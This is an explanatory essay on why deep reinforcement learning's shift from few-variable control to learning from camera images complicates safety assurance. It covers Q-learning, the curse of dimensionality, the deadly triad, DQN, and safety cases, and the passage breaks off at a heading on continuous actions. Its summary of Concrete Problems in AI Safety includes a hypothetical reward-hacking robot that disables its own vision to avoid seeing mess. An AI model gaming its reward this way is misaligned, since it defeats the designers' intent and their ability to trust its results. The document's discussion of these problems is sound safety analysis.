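# Why deep reinforcement learning's move from low-dimensional control to high-dimensional tasks raised new safety concerns for autonomous systems

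## Reinforcement learning, dimension and what safety assurance requires

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) that scores the results, and shifts towards the actions that scored higher. For decades the method worked mostly on problems that a few numbers could describe, such as keeping a pole upright on a moving cart. Deep reinforcement learning largely removed that limit by using a many-layered neural network. *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arulkumaran, Deisenroth and colleagues, 2017) traces the field's rapid growth to a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, and describes robots that learned to control their movements directly from camera images.

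A machine that can learn from camera images is a candidate for work in traffic, in the air and next to people, where a mistake can injure someone. Engineers already had ways of showing that a controller was safe enough for such work, but had developed them mostly for controllers with few inputs and a design that a person could read. It is far from obvious that these methods carry over to machines that learn from camera images.

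### The decision problem

Picture a robot arm at a workbench that must set a mug down within reach of a person sitting opposite. Researchers write such a task as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- A set of states. A state is the full physical description of the system at one moment: the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, the position of the mug, the position and velocity of the person's hand.
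- A set of actions, here the turning forces that the joint motors can apply.
- Transition dynamics, which give the probability of each possible next state once the current state and action are fixed. Mechanics settles most of this for the arm. The person is the uncertain part.
- A reward function, for instance +1 when the mug stands in its place, −10 if the arm touches the person, and 0 otherwise.
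- A discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This limits what can count as a state. For example, a hand's state has to include velocity as well as position, because a resting hand and a hand reaching for the mug can be at the same point for an instant.

A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent (the learning program, with the arm it drives) chooses an action. Running a policy from start to finish produces a series of rewards, and their discounted sum is the return:

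$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_{t+1}$$

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows policy π. The function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in that state and then follows π. The goal is a policy with the highest expected return. Control engineers had long solved such problems using a model of the transitions between states. A reinforcement learning agent has no such model, as Arulkumaran and colleagues explain, and must learn what its actions do by taking them.

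Suppose, with invented numbers, that γ is 0.99. On a direct route the arm places the mug at step 100, but in one attempt in a hundred it touches the person at step 50, which ends the attempt. Success is then worth 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37, and a touch subtracts 10 × 0.99⁴⁹, or about 6.1. The route's value is 0.99 × 0.37 − 0.01 × 6.1, roughly 0.30. A detour that never touches anyone takes 200 steps and is worth 0.14. The optimal policy therefore takes the direct route and hits someone once in a hundred attempts. Raising the penalty to about 38 reverses the choice, but the value is still an average, while a safety requirement usually sets a limit. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) make the same point more generally in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, noting that maximising expected return does not by itself account for the safety of the decisions along the way.

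### State, observation and action

Dimension is the number of separate values needed to describe something. If the arm has seven joints, their angles and speeds take 14 numbers. The mug's position and orientation take 6, and the position and velocity of the person's nearer hand take another 6. This simplified state therefore has 26 dimensions. An action has 7 dimensions, one per motor.

The arm's program receives an observation, meaning whatever the sensors deliver, instead of those 26 numbers. A modest colour camera with 640 by 480 pixels and three values per pixel delivers 921,600 numbers per frame. Most of them are redundant, yet the image is incomplete because a single frame contains no velocities and the mug may hide the hand.

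Researchers call this condition partial observability, and *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats it as the normal case. The standard remedy is to maintain a belief, a probability for every possible state given all past observations and actions. A correct belief is enough for optimal decisions, but *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview, calls computing it and the resulting policy "wildly intractable". *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that planning under partial observability is in general PSPACE-complete, which means it is widely believed to have no efficient general method, and that the experience needed for learning grows exponentially unless the problem has helpful structure.

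To reduce the loss of information, practitioners feed the network several recent frames at once or use a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) recommends both methods. Two successive frames show how fast a visible hand is moving, but no number of frames can show a hand that stayed behind the mug in all of them.

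This matters for safety because engineers define danger in terms of states. The unsafe set, the states that the system must never reach, might contain every state in which the gripper touches the person. A controller that works from joint angles and a measured distance can compare its inputs with that set directly. Those measurements contain errors, but an engineer can usually write down how a reading relates to the true value and bound the error. Nobody has such a formula relating 921,600 pixel values to the distance to a hand.

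### The closed loop

In a closed loop, each action changes the world and therefore the next observation. When the arm moves its gripper, the gripper blocks part of the camera's view, the person leans back, and the arm's next action depends on the new image.

A reinforcement learning policy's errors can affect its later inputs, unlike those of an image classifier labelling separate photographs. If a policy misjudges the hand's position by two centimetres, it moves the gripper based on that error, perhaps into a position that training hardly covered, where the next misjudgement is larger. An arm that acts 20 times a second makes 72,000 decisions an hour, so even an error rate of one in 10,000 means about seven bad decisions an hour. Most will do no harm because the next action corrects them. Engineers have to look at sequences to find the harmful ones, and Imrie and colleagues give this as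 a reason why engineers find it hard to say what "safe" means for a single pairing of state and action.

### What engineers have to show

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes safety-critical systems by the consequences of failure, such as loss of life or property. By that description, the arm with the mug is safety-critical, unlike a policy that plays Atari. Anyone who wants to use the arm must therefore supply safety assurance, which is the evidence and argument that it is acceptably safe for a stated use. The resulting document is called a safety case. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) adopts a common definition of it as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe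 for a given application in a given environment.

The argument needs a stated hazard. Under the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, which SEBoK's *System Safety* quotes, a hazard is any existing or possible condition that might cause an accident in which people are killed or hurt, or property or the environment is damaged. For the arm, one hazard is the gripper moving fast close to a person's hand.

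Safety assurance also needs a stated operating domain, the conditions for which the safety claim holds. This is hard to specify. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose domain description lists "walls" and "doors" but omits their material, although a laser rangefinder may fail to detect glass. A shuttle bus in a pedestrian area needs separate entries for children and adults. Adding detail multiplies the combinations until no one can analyse them, and Hawkins and colleagues consider a complete list of scenarios impossible for an open environment such as a city street.

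Then comes the evidence, of which there are three kinds.

Formal verification proves that a policy satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. But the proof applies to a formal model, so someone has to justify the claim that the model resembles the real machine and its surroundings. Hawkins and colleagues advise using verification cautiously for autonomous systems and combining it with testing.

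Testing means running the system and recording what happens. Results from the real machine in its real setting are easy to defend as relevant, but no one can run every case. Simulation allows far more cases, including rare and dangerous ones, but testers must then show that the simulator is faithful.

Checks during operation are designed to catch errors the policy may make before they cause harm. A separate component might replace a dangerous action with one known to be safe, or detect that the machine has left its operating domain and bring it to a low-risk stop. Such a component needs reliable information about the state and a safe action to fall back on.

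Imrie and colleagues did much of this for a small simulated delivery vehicle. Its neural network takes 48 range-sensor readings and sets 2 wheel speeds. One team trained and tested the policy, and a separate verification team then ran 500 missions from random starting positions and 250 that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from an obstacle. That team also used model checking, an automated form of proof.

| Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
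|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.51 on average | 23.48 on average | 17.52 on average |
| Collide in at most 10% of missions | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed from random starts but missed two of its three requirements near the obstacle, so the team recommended revising the training and test plans. Even the passes are uncertain. With 500 missions, the sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so a result of 60.8% does not establish that the true rate is above 60%. With 250 missions it is about six points, which makes the failure at 57.6% just as uncertain. The requirement on unsafe zones is a limit, but an average of 15.51 steps is compatible with many missions above 20. The model checking proved properties of a simplified description with four variables,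 not of the network itself, and the team had estimated that description's transition probabilities from 5,000 further trials. The system had only 48 inputs and no camera, and the example assumed that the simulator was perfect.

### The claim under examination

The thesis is that the step which made learned control useful also removed conditions on which all three kinds of evidence rested.

The state of the pole on the cart has four dimensions: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turn. An engineer can state the operating domain as four ranges of numbers. Within those ranges a proof has a definite set of inputs to cover, and a tester can space trials closely enough to leave only small gaps. A monitor can measure the four quantities and cut the power when one of them leaves its range. If the input is instead a camera image of a person at a bench, no one can write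 down which arrays of pixels count as "an adult in ordinary indoor light", so a proof has no clear set to cover. The number of test cases needed to keep the gaps small grows exponentially with the number of variables, which is known as the curse of dimensionality. The monitor needs the person's position, which it may have to estimate from the same camera. Corso and colleagues report that the complexity of autonomous systems often rules out formal verification and that real-world testing can be too dangerous during development, so engineers turn to simulation.

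These safety problems may not all be due to higher dimension. The move to images coincided with other changes, including opaque networks, messier surroundings and less human supervision, and any of these could be the cause. So it matters how each problem looked when there were only a few variables.

### Early warnings

Researchers raised the concern almost as soon as the capability arrived. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote a year after the Atari program's publication. They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design, and set out five research problems with the help of a fictional office-cleaning robot:

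- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Avoiding reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing what the designer wanted: paid for seeing no mess, the robot disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should treat a stray sweet wrapper and a stray phone differently, but it cannot ask a human about every object.
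- Safe exploration: trying out mopping techniques is fine, and putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet is not.
- Robustness to distributional shift: habits learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" identifies three trends that make problems such as side effects and reward hacking more pressing: reinforcement learning, more complex agents and environments, and growing autonomy. It notes that the problems can exist without any of these trends. TheTREND toward complexity is the most relevant to the move to high-dimensional tasks. Side effects are much more likely in a complex environment than in a simple task like pole balancing, where there is nothing else to damage, and an agent may need some sophistication to game its reward dangerously. The paper suggests that this may explain why earlier researchers had paid these problems so little attention.

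Arulkumaran, whose survey had presented learning from pixels as a step towards autonomous systems, later co-wrote a paper more concerned with their risks. *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) observes that an agent which learns by trial and error has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it, which is unacceptable for a car among pedestrians. The paper says that adequate methods for verifying safety were lacking even for "frozen" systems, whose learning stops before deployment, and that systems which keep learning would be harder to verify. It also doubts that human oversight would make up for this. For example, a system that manages a building's energy may make too many small adjustments for anyone to review, even afterwards. Designers can add thresholds that switch the system off and alert someone, but the paper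 leaves open whether that is sufficient oversight.

Both papers argue from examples and earlier research, and neither measures how often such failures occur. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (October 2026) raises the same concern, still describing autonomous systems as lacking well-understood safety guarantees.

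## Why classical reinforcement learning handled only a few variables

Pole balancing, the harmless task in those early warnings, was typical of what reinforcement learning could handle before deep networks. The main reason is that the number of situations a learner has to tell apart grows exponentially with the number of variables. People found ways around this, some of them very good, but most needed a person to decide beforehand which features of the task mattered.

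### Learning with a table

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is the plainest example of classical reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table with a row for every state and a column for every action. Each entry Q(s,a) is its current estimate of the Q function for the best possible policy. After every step the agent corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\right]$$

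The reward the agent just received is r, and s′ is the state it has reached. The maximum is the highest entry in the row for s′, which is the best return the agent currently expects from that state, and γ discounts it. The whole bracket is the target. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the target. For example, if the old entry is 2, the reward is 1, the best entry in the next row is 3, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, then the target is 3.97 and the entry rises to about 2.2.

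The target is partly a guess because it includes another estimate from the table, a practice called bootstrapping. The target is also calculated as if the agent will next take the action with the highest estimated value, even if it actually takes a different one. The agent can therefore learn about one policy while following another, which is called off-policy learning.

It is not obvious that a table which corrects itself from its own guesses should end up right. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that it does, with probability 1, under these conditions:

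- The world has finitely many states and actions, and the table has a separate entry for each pair.
- The rewards have an upper and a lower bound.
- The learning rates for each entry add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number. Rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on qualify. Their sum grows without limit, so learning can overcome any bad starting value, while their squares add up to about 0.64, so random noise averages out.
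- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

The proof uses an imaginary card game. Each card records one experience, and the cards are stacked with the newest on top. To take an action in some state, the player searches down from the top for a card with the same state and action, accepts it with probability α, and otherwise keeps searching. After accepting a card, the player receives its recorded reward, moves to its recorded next state, and continues with only the cards below it. The current Q-table contains exactly the optimal values of this game. As the stack grows, the game's probabilities and rewards approach those of the real world, and so do its optimal values.

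Watkins and Dayan concede that requiring infinitely many visits to each state and action may look like a strong condition, but argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less. Trying every action repeatedly is tedious with a pendulum, but a robot arm working next to a person would have to try every motor force beside the person's hand. The theorem also describes only what happens in the limit, and doesn't specify how many trials make the table good enough.

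### Counting the cells

A pendulum on a motor has two state variables, its angle and its rate of turn. Both are continuous, so they have to be divided into bins to fit in a table. With 100 bins each, there are 10,000 combinations. The motor can push left, push right or do nothing, so the table needs 30,000 entries.

The seven-joint arm has 14 variables for its joints alone. Dividing each into only 10 bins gives 10¹⁴ cells. If each joint motor has the same three options, there are 3⁷, or 2,187, combined actions, and the table has about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ entries.

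Arulkumaran and colleagues trace the old limit to the amount of memory, computation and experience (samples) that learning required. The figures below assume 4 bytes per entry, a computer that makes a billion updates a second, and a machine that makes 20 decisions a second.

| | Pendulum | Seven-joint arm |
|---|---|---|
| Table entries | 30,000 | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Memory | 120 kilobytes | 875 petabytes |
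| Computing time to update every entry once | 0.03 milliseconds | 7 years |
| Operating time to try every entry once | 25 minutes | 350 million years |

Money can buy more memory and faster computers, up to a point, but it can't make a real robot arm move faster. If the environment is at all random, the arm also needs far more than one trial for each table entry. Simulation reduces the need for real-world trials, mainly by replacing them with computation.

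Ten bins per variable are also too coarse for safety. If a joint turns through 300 degrees, each bin spans 30 degrees, which at the shoulder of a 70-centimetre arm moves the gripper about 37 centimetres. Touching the person and missing by a comfortable margin would often fall into the same cell. Making the bins ten times finer raises the count to 10²⁸ cells. Binning also weakens the theorem, because two states in the same cell can lead to different next states, so the cell alone no longer determines what is likely to happen next.

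Images make the problem even worse. The Atari program took in a stack of four 84-by-84-pixel images, or 28,224 values. Even if every pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10⁸⁴⁹⁶ possible stacks. Almost all of them are visual static that would never appear in a game, but the designer of a table would still need to list every stack that could appear, which nobody can do.

Richard Bellman ran into the same growth in the 1950s, on far smaller computers. His *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954) set out a mathematical theory of decisions made in many stages. Two years later, in the preface to a technical report, he wrote that finding a solution is "quite definitely not routine when the number of variables is large", and grouped the difficulties under the heading "the curse of dimensionality". Course notes from Queen's University, *The Curse of Dimensionality*, quote both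 phrases.

The curse of dimensionality also affects methods that don't use tables. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Curse of dimension*, mathematicians have proved that for many problems, including approximating functions and global optimisation, even the best possible algorithm needs computation that grows exponentially with the dimension. (Convex optimisation is an exception.) So a method that handles many variables must be exploiting some structure that the particular problem has and the worst case lacks.

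### Features designed by people

For decades, people supplied that structure. Bellman and Dreyfus (1959), in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, already wanted to use approximation to save memory. They described the bargain as paying with computing time, which was expensive, for "additional memory capacity, which does not exist". This is function approximation, and its simplest form is a weighted sum:

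$$\hat V(s) = w_1 x_1(s) + w_2 x_2(s) + \dots + w_n x_n(s)$$

The x terms are features, quantities that a person chose to compute from the state. The algorithm learns only the weights w, shifting them slightly after each step to move the estimate towards the target. Each experience changes the estimate for every state with the same features, so the agent no longer has to visit each state separately.

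Tile coding was a popular way of making features. The designer lays several coarse grids over the state space, each slightly offset from the others. Each tile is a feature that equals 1 if the state lies inside it and 0 otherwise, so the estimate is the sum of the weights of the tiles that contain the state. Neighbouring states share most of their tiles, so updating the estimate for one also changes the estimates for the others. Because the grids are offset, together they still distinguish states more finely than any single grid could.

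With many variables, the largest reductions in the number of weights come from leaving out combinations of variables. Suppose a designer assumes that the arm's 14 variables hardly interact, and so uses eight grids for each variable alone and two for each pair, with ten tiles along each side. That takes 19,320 weights instead of 10¹⁴ cells. But the gripper's position depends on all seven joint angles together, and a sum of terms for single variables and pairs cannot in general express that. More training will not correct this unless someone adds a suitable feature, such as the distance between gripper and hand.

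In robotics, people more often simplified the policy itself. Policy search adjusts a policy's parameters directly, by running the policy and comparing the returns. *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (Levine, Finn and colleagues, 2015) lists earlier uses of such learning, including helicopter flight by Ng and colleagues and walking gaits by Kohl and Stone and by Tedrake and colleagues, all from 2004. Classical methods therefore worked on real machines with difficult dynamics, but learning typically covered only one component. That component often relied on a hand-designed controller to handle the low-level movements, and it received processed input, for example from an existing vision system.

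Researchers kept the learned part small because each run of the policy produces only one number, the return, to guide the adjustment of every parameter. The more parameters there are, the less information a run provides about any one of them. Levine and colleagues cite a 2013 survey by Deisenroth and colleagues for the rule of thumb that policy search without a model of the transitions works poorly once a policy has more than about 100 parameters.

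They were presenting a rival method, so their comparison calls for some caution, but their simulations fit the rule. They used two older methods to train a neural network with a few hundred parameters to propel a three-link swimming snake. With one method the snake covered half a metre after 4,000 trials, and with the other it covered 2.1 metres after 3,000. The new method reached such distances with many fewer trials. In another task, the policy had to find a hole without being told its exact position and push a peg into it. The best result from the older methods was one hole out of four, in the two-dimensional version. For comparison, the network that Levine and colleagues later trained with camera images had about 92,000 parameters.

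### The backgammon exception

Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ positions, too many for a table, but a neural network learned to play it well in the early 1990s. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the method. The network estimated the probable outcome from a board position. The program played both sides, always choosing the move with the best estimate, and after each move the algorithm shifted the earlier estimates towards the newest one. At the end of the game, it used the actual result instead of an estimate. Because the network's weights were random at the start, the first games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves.

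In the first experiments, the input was only the number of checkers at each location. After 200,000 games against itself, a network with 40 hidden units (internal nodes between input and output) played at a strong intermediate level, about as well as Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on expert games using hand-designed features. Even if every game had lasted a thousand moves, the games would have covered at most one position in 500 billion, so the network must have generalised to positions outside its training.

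Human knowledge still helped. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the input, the resulting program, TD-Gammon, surpassed all its predecessors. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three top players in 1991, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

Tesauro remarked that reinforcement learning had produced few other practical successes on large problems. Backgammon probably suited the method unusually well because a computer can simulate the game exactly and with little computation, trying a bad move hurts nobody, and the dice lead to varied positions without deliberate exploration.

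### Why adding a neural network was not enough

Replacing the table in Q-learning with a neural network, as TD-Gammon might suggest, would not necessarily have solved the remaining problems. Networks with many layers were hard to train because the error signal tended to fade or explode on its way back through the layers. A further problem, specific to reinforcement learning, was that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a table, as Watkins had shown in 1989. This problem arises even when a simple weighted sum replaces the table.

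Suppose a formula with a single weight w estimates the value of one state as w and the value of the next as 2w, and the step between them earns no reward. If w is 10, the first state looks undervalued, since it leads to a state estimated at 20. The update therefore raises w to nearly 11, but this also raises the second estimate to nearly 22, so the gap grows. Each such update multiplies w by 1 + α(2γ − 1), where α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, w passes 100,000 within 100 updates. This could not happen in a table, because raising one entry leaves the others unchanged.

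Normally the agent would continue from the second state, find that the predicted reward never comes, and lower w again. The estimate grows without limit only if the agent keeps updating the first state without enough correction from later states.

This happens in Baird's counterexample, a problem from 1995 with seven states and two actions. One action always leads to the seventh state, and the other leads to one of the first six at random. Every reward is zero, so the true value of every state is zero. The formula uses eight weights to estimate the first six states as 2w₁ + w₈, 2w₂ + w₈ and so on, and the seventh as w₇ + 2w₈. Setting all the weights to zero would make every estimate exactly right.

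The agent takes the random action six times out of seven, but is learning the value of always taking the other action. The weight w₇ starts at 10 and the other weights start at 1, so the estimate is 12 for the seventh state and 3 for each of the others. Under the policy being evaluated, each of the other six states leads to the seventh, so updates in those six states raise w₈, which counts double in the seventh state's estimate. Updates in the seventh state lower that estimate only slightly, because the state leads back to itself and its target is 99% of its current estimate.

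The weights grow without limit for any positive learning rate, even when the algorithm knows all the transition probabilities and updates every state in regular sweeps. So the growth isn't caused by noise or missing knowledge of the environment. The estimates converge if the algorithm updates each state as often as the evaluated policy would visit it, which means updating mostly the seventh state.

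van Hasselt, Doron and Strub (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning And The Deadly Triad*, take their title from Sutton and Barto's name for this combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning. With any two of them, algorithms can avoid the instability. TD-Gammon learned about the policy it was playing, so it did without off-policy learning. Gordon, in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, studied V(0), the type of algorithm behind TD-Gammon, and proved that its weights may oscillate within a bounded region but cannot diverge. Even this reassurance is for weighted sums, which TD-Gammon's network was not.

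Function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning are each hard to give up. Large problems require function approximation. Without bootstrapping, the agent has to wait for complete returns and often needs more experience. Without off-policy learning, it cannot evaluate its own policy from recordings of a human driver, which is a particular drawback for machines that are dangerous to experiment with.

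Combining all three elements of the triad is risky but can work. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that several algorithms do so successfully, and conclude that the theory has at least a partial gap. In more recent lecture slides, Hanna, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, treats each element as a matter of degree. For example, a target network (a slowly changing copy that computes the targets) reduces bootstrapping, and the choice of which stored experiences to replay controls how off-policy the updates are. Such algorithms often work, but Watkins and Dayan's guarantee does not cover them.

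### What engineers could check

An engineer can print the pendulum's policy as a grid of 100 by 100 cells, with one colour for each action, and easily spot a patch where the motor pushes the wrong way. If the engineer can start the pendulum in any state, 25 minutes of decisions are enough to test every cell once. Given a model of the pendulum, a short program can also follow each cell forwards and find those that lead to the unsafe set, although the curse of dimensionality also makes this kind of exact analysis impractical as variables are added.

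Hand-designed features offered less than this but were still useful. Each weight applies to a named quantity, so if the arm's value estimate has a positive weight on closeness to the person's hand, a reader can suspect a mistake before anyone switches on the arm. The list of features also shows what the controller cannot respond to. If no feature concerns people, no amount of training will make the arm avoid them. Where a small learned policy sat between an existing vision system and a hand-designed controller, engineers could test those two parts separately.

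Classical systems were not always easy to interpret. Nobody reads 19,320 tile weights one by one, and hashing, a common memory-saving trick that lets unrelated regions share a weight, made them even harder to understand. TD-Gammon was already opaque, even though its input was a board rather than a camera image. Tesauro found patterns in its weights that roughly matched features an expert might use, but nobody can tell from such patterns which move the program will make in a new position. Reinforcement learning systems therefore lost their readability when they adopted neural networks, before they took images as input. Size was still the underlying cause, because backgammon's 10²⁰ positions had ruled out a table.

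## How deep networks made learning from images possible

Attempts to apply TD-Gammon's method to chess, Go and checkers were less successful, and many researchers came to believe that backgammon was a special case. Most of the field went back to weighted sums of features, where convergence was easier to prove. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues describe this history in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), the program that ended this period.

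### From pixels to values

DQN is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. The program turns each Atari screen grey, shrinks it and crops it to 84 by 84 pixels. It then stacks the last four images so that movement is visible. To save computation, the agent sees and acts on only every fourth frame. In Space Invaders this made the lasers invisible, because they blink at the same rhythm, and the agent could not have learned to respond to them however long it trained. Mnih and colleagues therefore switched to every third frame for that game.

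The stack of images passes through four layers:

1. Sixteen filters, each covering 8 by 8 pixels, slide across the images in steps of four pixels. A filter is a small set of weights that gives a high number wherever the images match its pattern. The result is 6,400 numbers.
2. Thirty-two smaller filters slide across those results and respond to combinations of patterns, which leaves 2,592 numbers.
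3. Each of 256 units computes its own weighted sum of all 2,592 numbers.
4. The output layer computes one number for each action the game allows, between 4 and 18 of them. Each number is an estimate of Q(s,a), and the agent usually takes the action with the highest one.

The first two layers are convolutional, so each filter uses the same weights at every position. The network therefore doesn't have to learn what a ball looks like separately for each part of the screen. Sharing weights also means that the first layer needs only about 4,100, whereas it would need 180 million if every pixel had a separate weight for each of the layer's 6,400 outputs. The whole network has about 680,000 weights.

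Training reduces the squared difference between the network's estimate and a target:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(y - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right], \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b;\theta^-)$$

Here θ is the network's current weights and θ⁻ is an earlier version of them. The target y is the same as in the table method, and is often called the Bellman target because it comes from Bellman's equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. Each update shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, so it changes the estimates for many images at once. Changing many estimates together lets the network generalise, but it is also how the estimates in Baird's counterexample diverged.

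### Keeping the training stable

Experience replay, which Mnih and colleagues took from Lin's 1993 work, reduces two sources of instability. The program stores each experience (state, action, reward and next state) in a memory that covers the latest million frames, and trains on 32 randomly drawn experiences at a time. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a network trained on them in order would keep adjusting to the current scene and get worse at handling others. Random draws break up these runs of similar images.

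The other source is a feedback loop between the policy and its training data. If moving left currently looks best, the agent mostly gathers experience from the left side of the screen. When the estimates change and moving right looks best, the data change too, and the estimates may swing back and forth or diverge. The replay memory dampens these swings by mixing data from many past versions of the policy. But the agent then learns mostly from actions that older policies chose, so replay requires off-policy learning, one element of the deadly triad.

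The target network addresses the problem of moving targets. Successive images look almost the same, so raising the estimate for one also tends to raise its target, as in the earlier example with estimates of w and 2w. The version of DQN that Mnih and a larger team published in *Nature* in 2015 calculates the targets with a separate copy of the network, which stays fixed for many updates before the program refreshes it. Between refreshes, the network learns to match fixed targets, which is much easier.

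In the same example, if w is 10 and the copy is frozen, the target for the first state stays at 19.8, and w stops rising at that value. After the next refresh, the target is about 39, and w starts rising again. The target network slows the runaway growth without removing its cause. The agent still needs enough experience from the second state to bring the estimate down, and replay makes that experience more likely to keep appearing.

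Mnih and colleagues also clipped the rewards during training, counting every gain as +1 and every loss as −1. This kept the errors at a similar size across games, so one learning rate worked for all of them. They acknowledge that the agent could then no longer tell large rewards from small ones. For the robot arm, clipping would shrink the penalty for touching a person from −10 to −1, the same size as the +1 reward for placing the mug.

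### The results

The 2013 paper used the same network and settings for seven games and trained on 10 million frames of each, about 46 hours of play. The scores below are averages, except the human score, which is an expert's median after around two hours of playing. The third column gives the better of two earlier learning methods that used weighted sums.

| Game | Random actions | Best earlier method | DQN | Human expert |
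|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the earlier methods in every game, even though their designers had made the images much easier to learn from, for example by removing the background and treating each colour separately. It also beat the human expert in three games. In Seaquest it reached only 6% of the expert's score, which Mnih and colleagues attribute to the game's need for a long-term strategy.

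The 2015 version covered 49 games and trained for much longer. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) rebuilt it and showed that other people could reproduce the achievement, though not the exact scores. The rebuilt program trained for 50 million decisions per game, or 200 million frames, which is more than five weeks of continuous play. It averaged 339 points in Breakout against the original's 401, and 6,309 in Seaquest against the original's 5,286. The paper attributes the differences to the choice of optimisation method and learning rate.

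The 2015 program, DQN, became known for playing at human level, which it did in many games. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, notes that its median score across 57 games stayed below that level even after 200 million frames. Rainbow, a later program that combined several improvements to DQN, passed it after 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, while people pick up most of these games within minutes.

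### Why the network could escape the counting argument

DQN learned from a tiny fraction of the image stacks that a table would have had to list. It could do so because the images of a game vary in far fewer ways than their pixels would allow. Apart from the score display, a stack of Pong images depends on about six numbers, which give the heights of the two paddles and the ball's position and velocity in two dimensions. The stacks therefore lie on or near a six-dimensional surface in a space of 28,224 dimensions.

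The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that real-world data generally have this kind of structure. A manifold is a smooth surface of any dimension, and its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated the intrinsic dimension of image datasets from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. These distances indicate dimension because doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours on a line but quadruples it on a flat surface. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 values each, their estimates were between 26 and 43.

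They also tested whether this number affects learning. They used an image generator to produce pictures of two dog breeds, varied how many of the generator's inputs were free to change, and trained a network to tell the breeds apart. With more free inputs, the network needed more training pictures to reach the same accuracy. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to as many as 256 pixels per side hardly changed the number needed. This is fairly direct evidence that having more pixels does not in itself make images much harder to learn from.

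Estimates of intrinsic dimension are rough. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, applied eight methods to face images that vary in only three ways and got estimates from 3.5 to 25.7. They also found that noise makes all the methods less accurate. *3L-D* (2026) reports a lower intrinsic dimension for clean video frames than for standard photograph collections, as expected when consecutive frames are similar.

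But low intrinsic dimension can't be the whole explanation. Dividing 26 dimensions into ten bins each still gives 10²⁶ cells, far more than the 10¹⁴ that made the table impractical for the robot arm. The network must also be using other regularities, such as the fact that similar images usually have similar values. Pope and colleagues conclude from their tests on real photographs that intrinsic dimension isn't the only factor that determines how many examples a network needs.

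Some theory covers states as well as images. Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025) proved in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* that the states an agent can reach during training lie on a manifold whose dimension grows at most in proportion to the number of action dimensions, however many variables describe the state. Roughly, an agent with few motors can push the system in only a few directions. The proof assumes a very wide two-layer network and a world without randomness, so it would not cover a robot arm working beside a person who moves unpredictably.

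In DQN, the 256 numbers in the third layer serve as the compact description. Nobody chooses what they represent, and training shapes them only through errors in predicted return, so they may omit anything that did not affect the return in the training data. If a hand never came near the gripper during training, two images that differ only in the hand's position can produce almost the same 256 numbers. The method also assumes that images seen in use will be similar to those seen in training, but the algorithm does not check this.

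### Continuous actions

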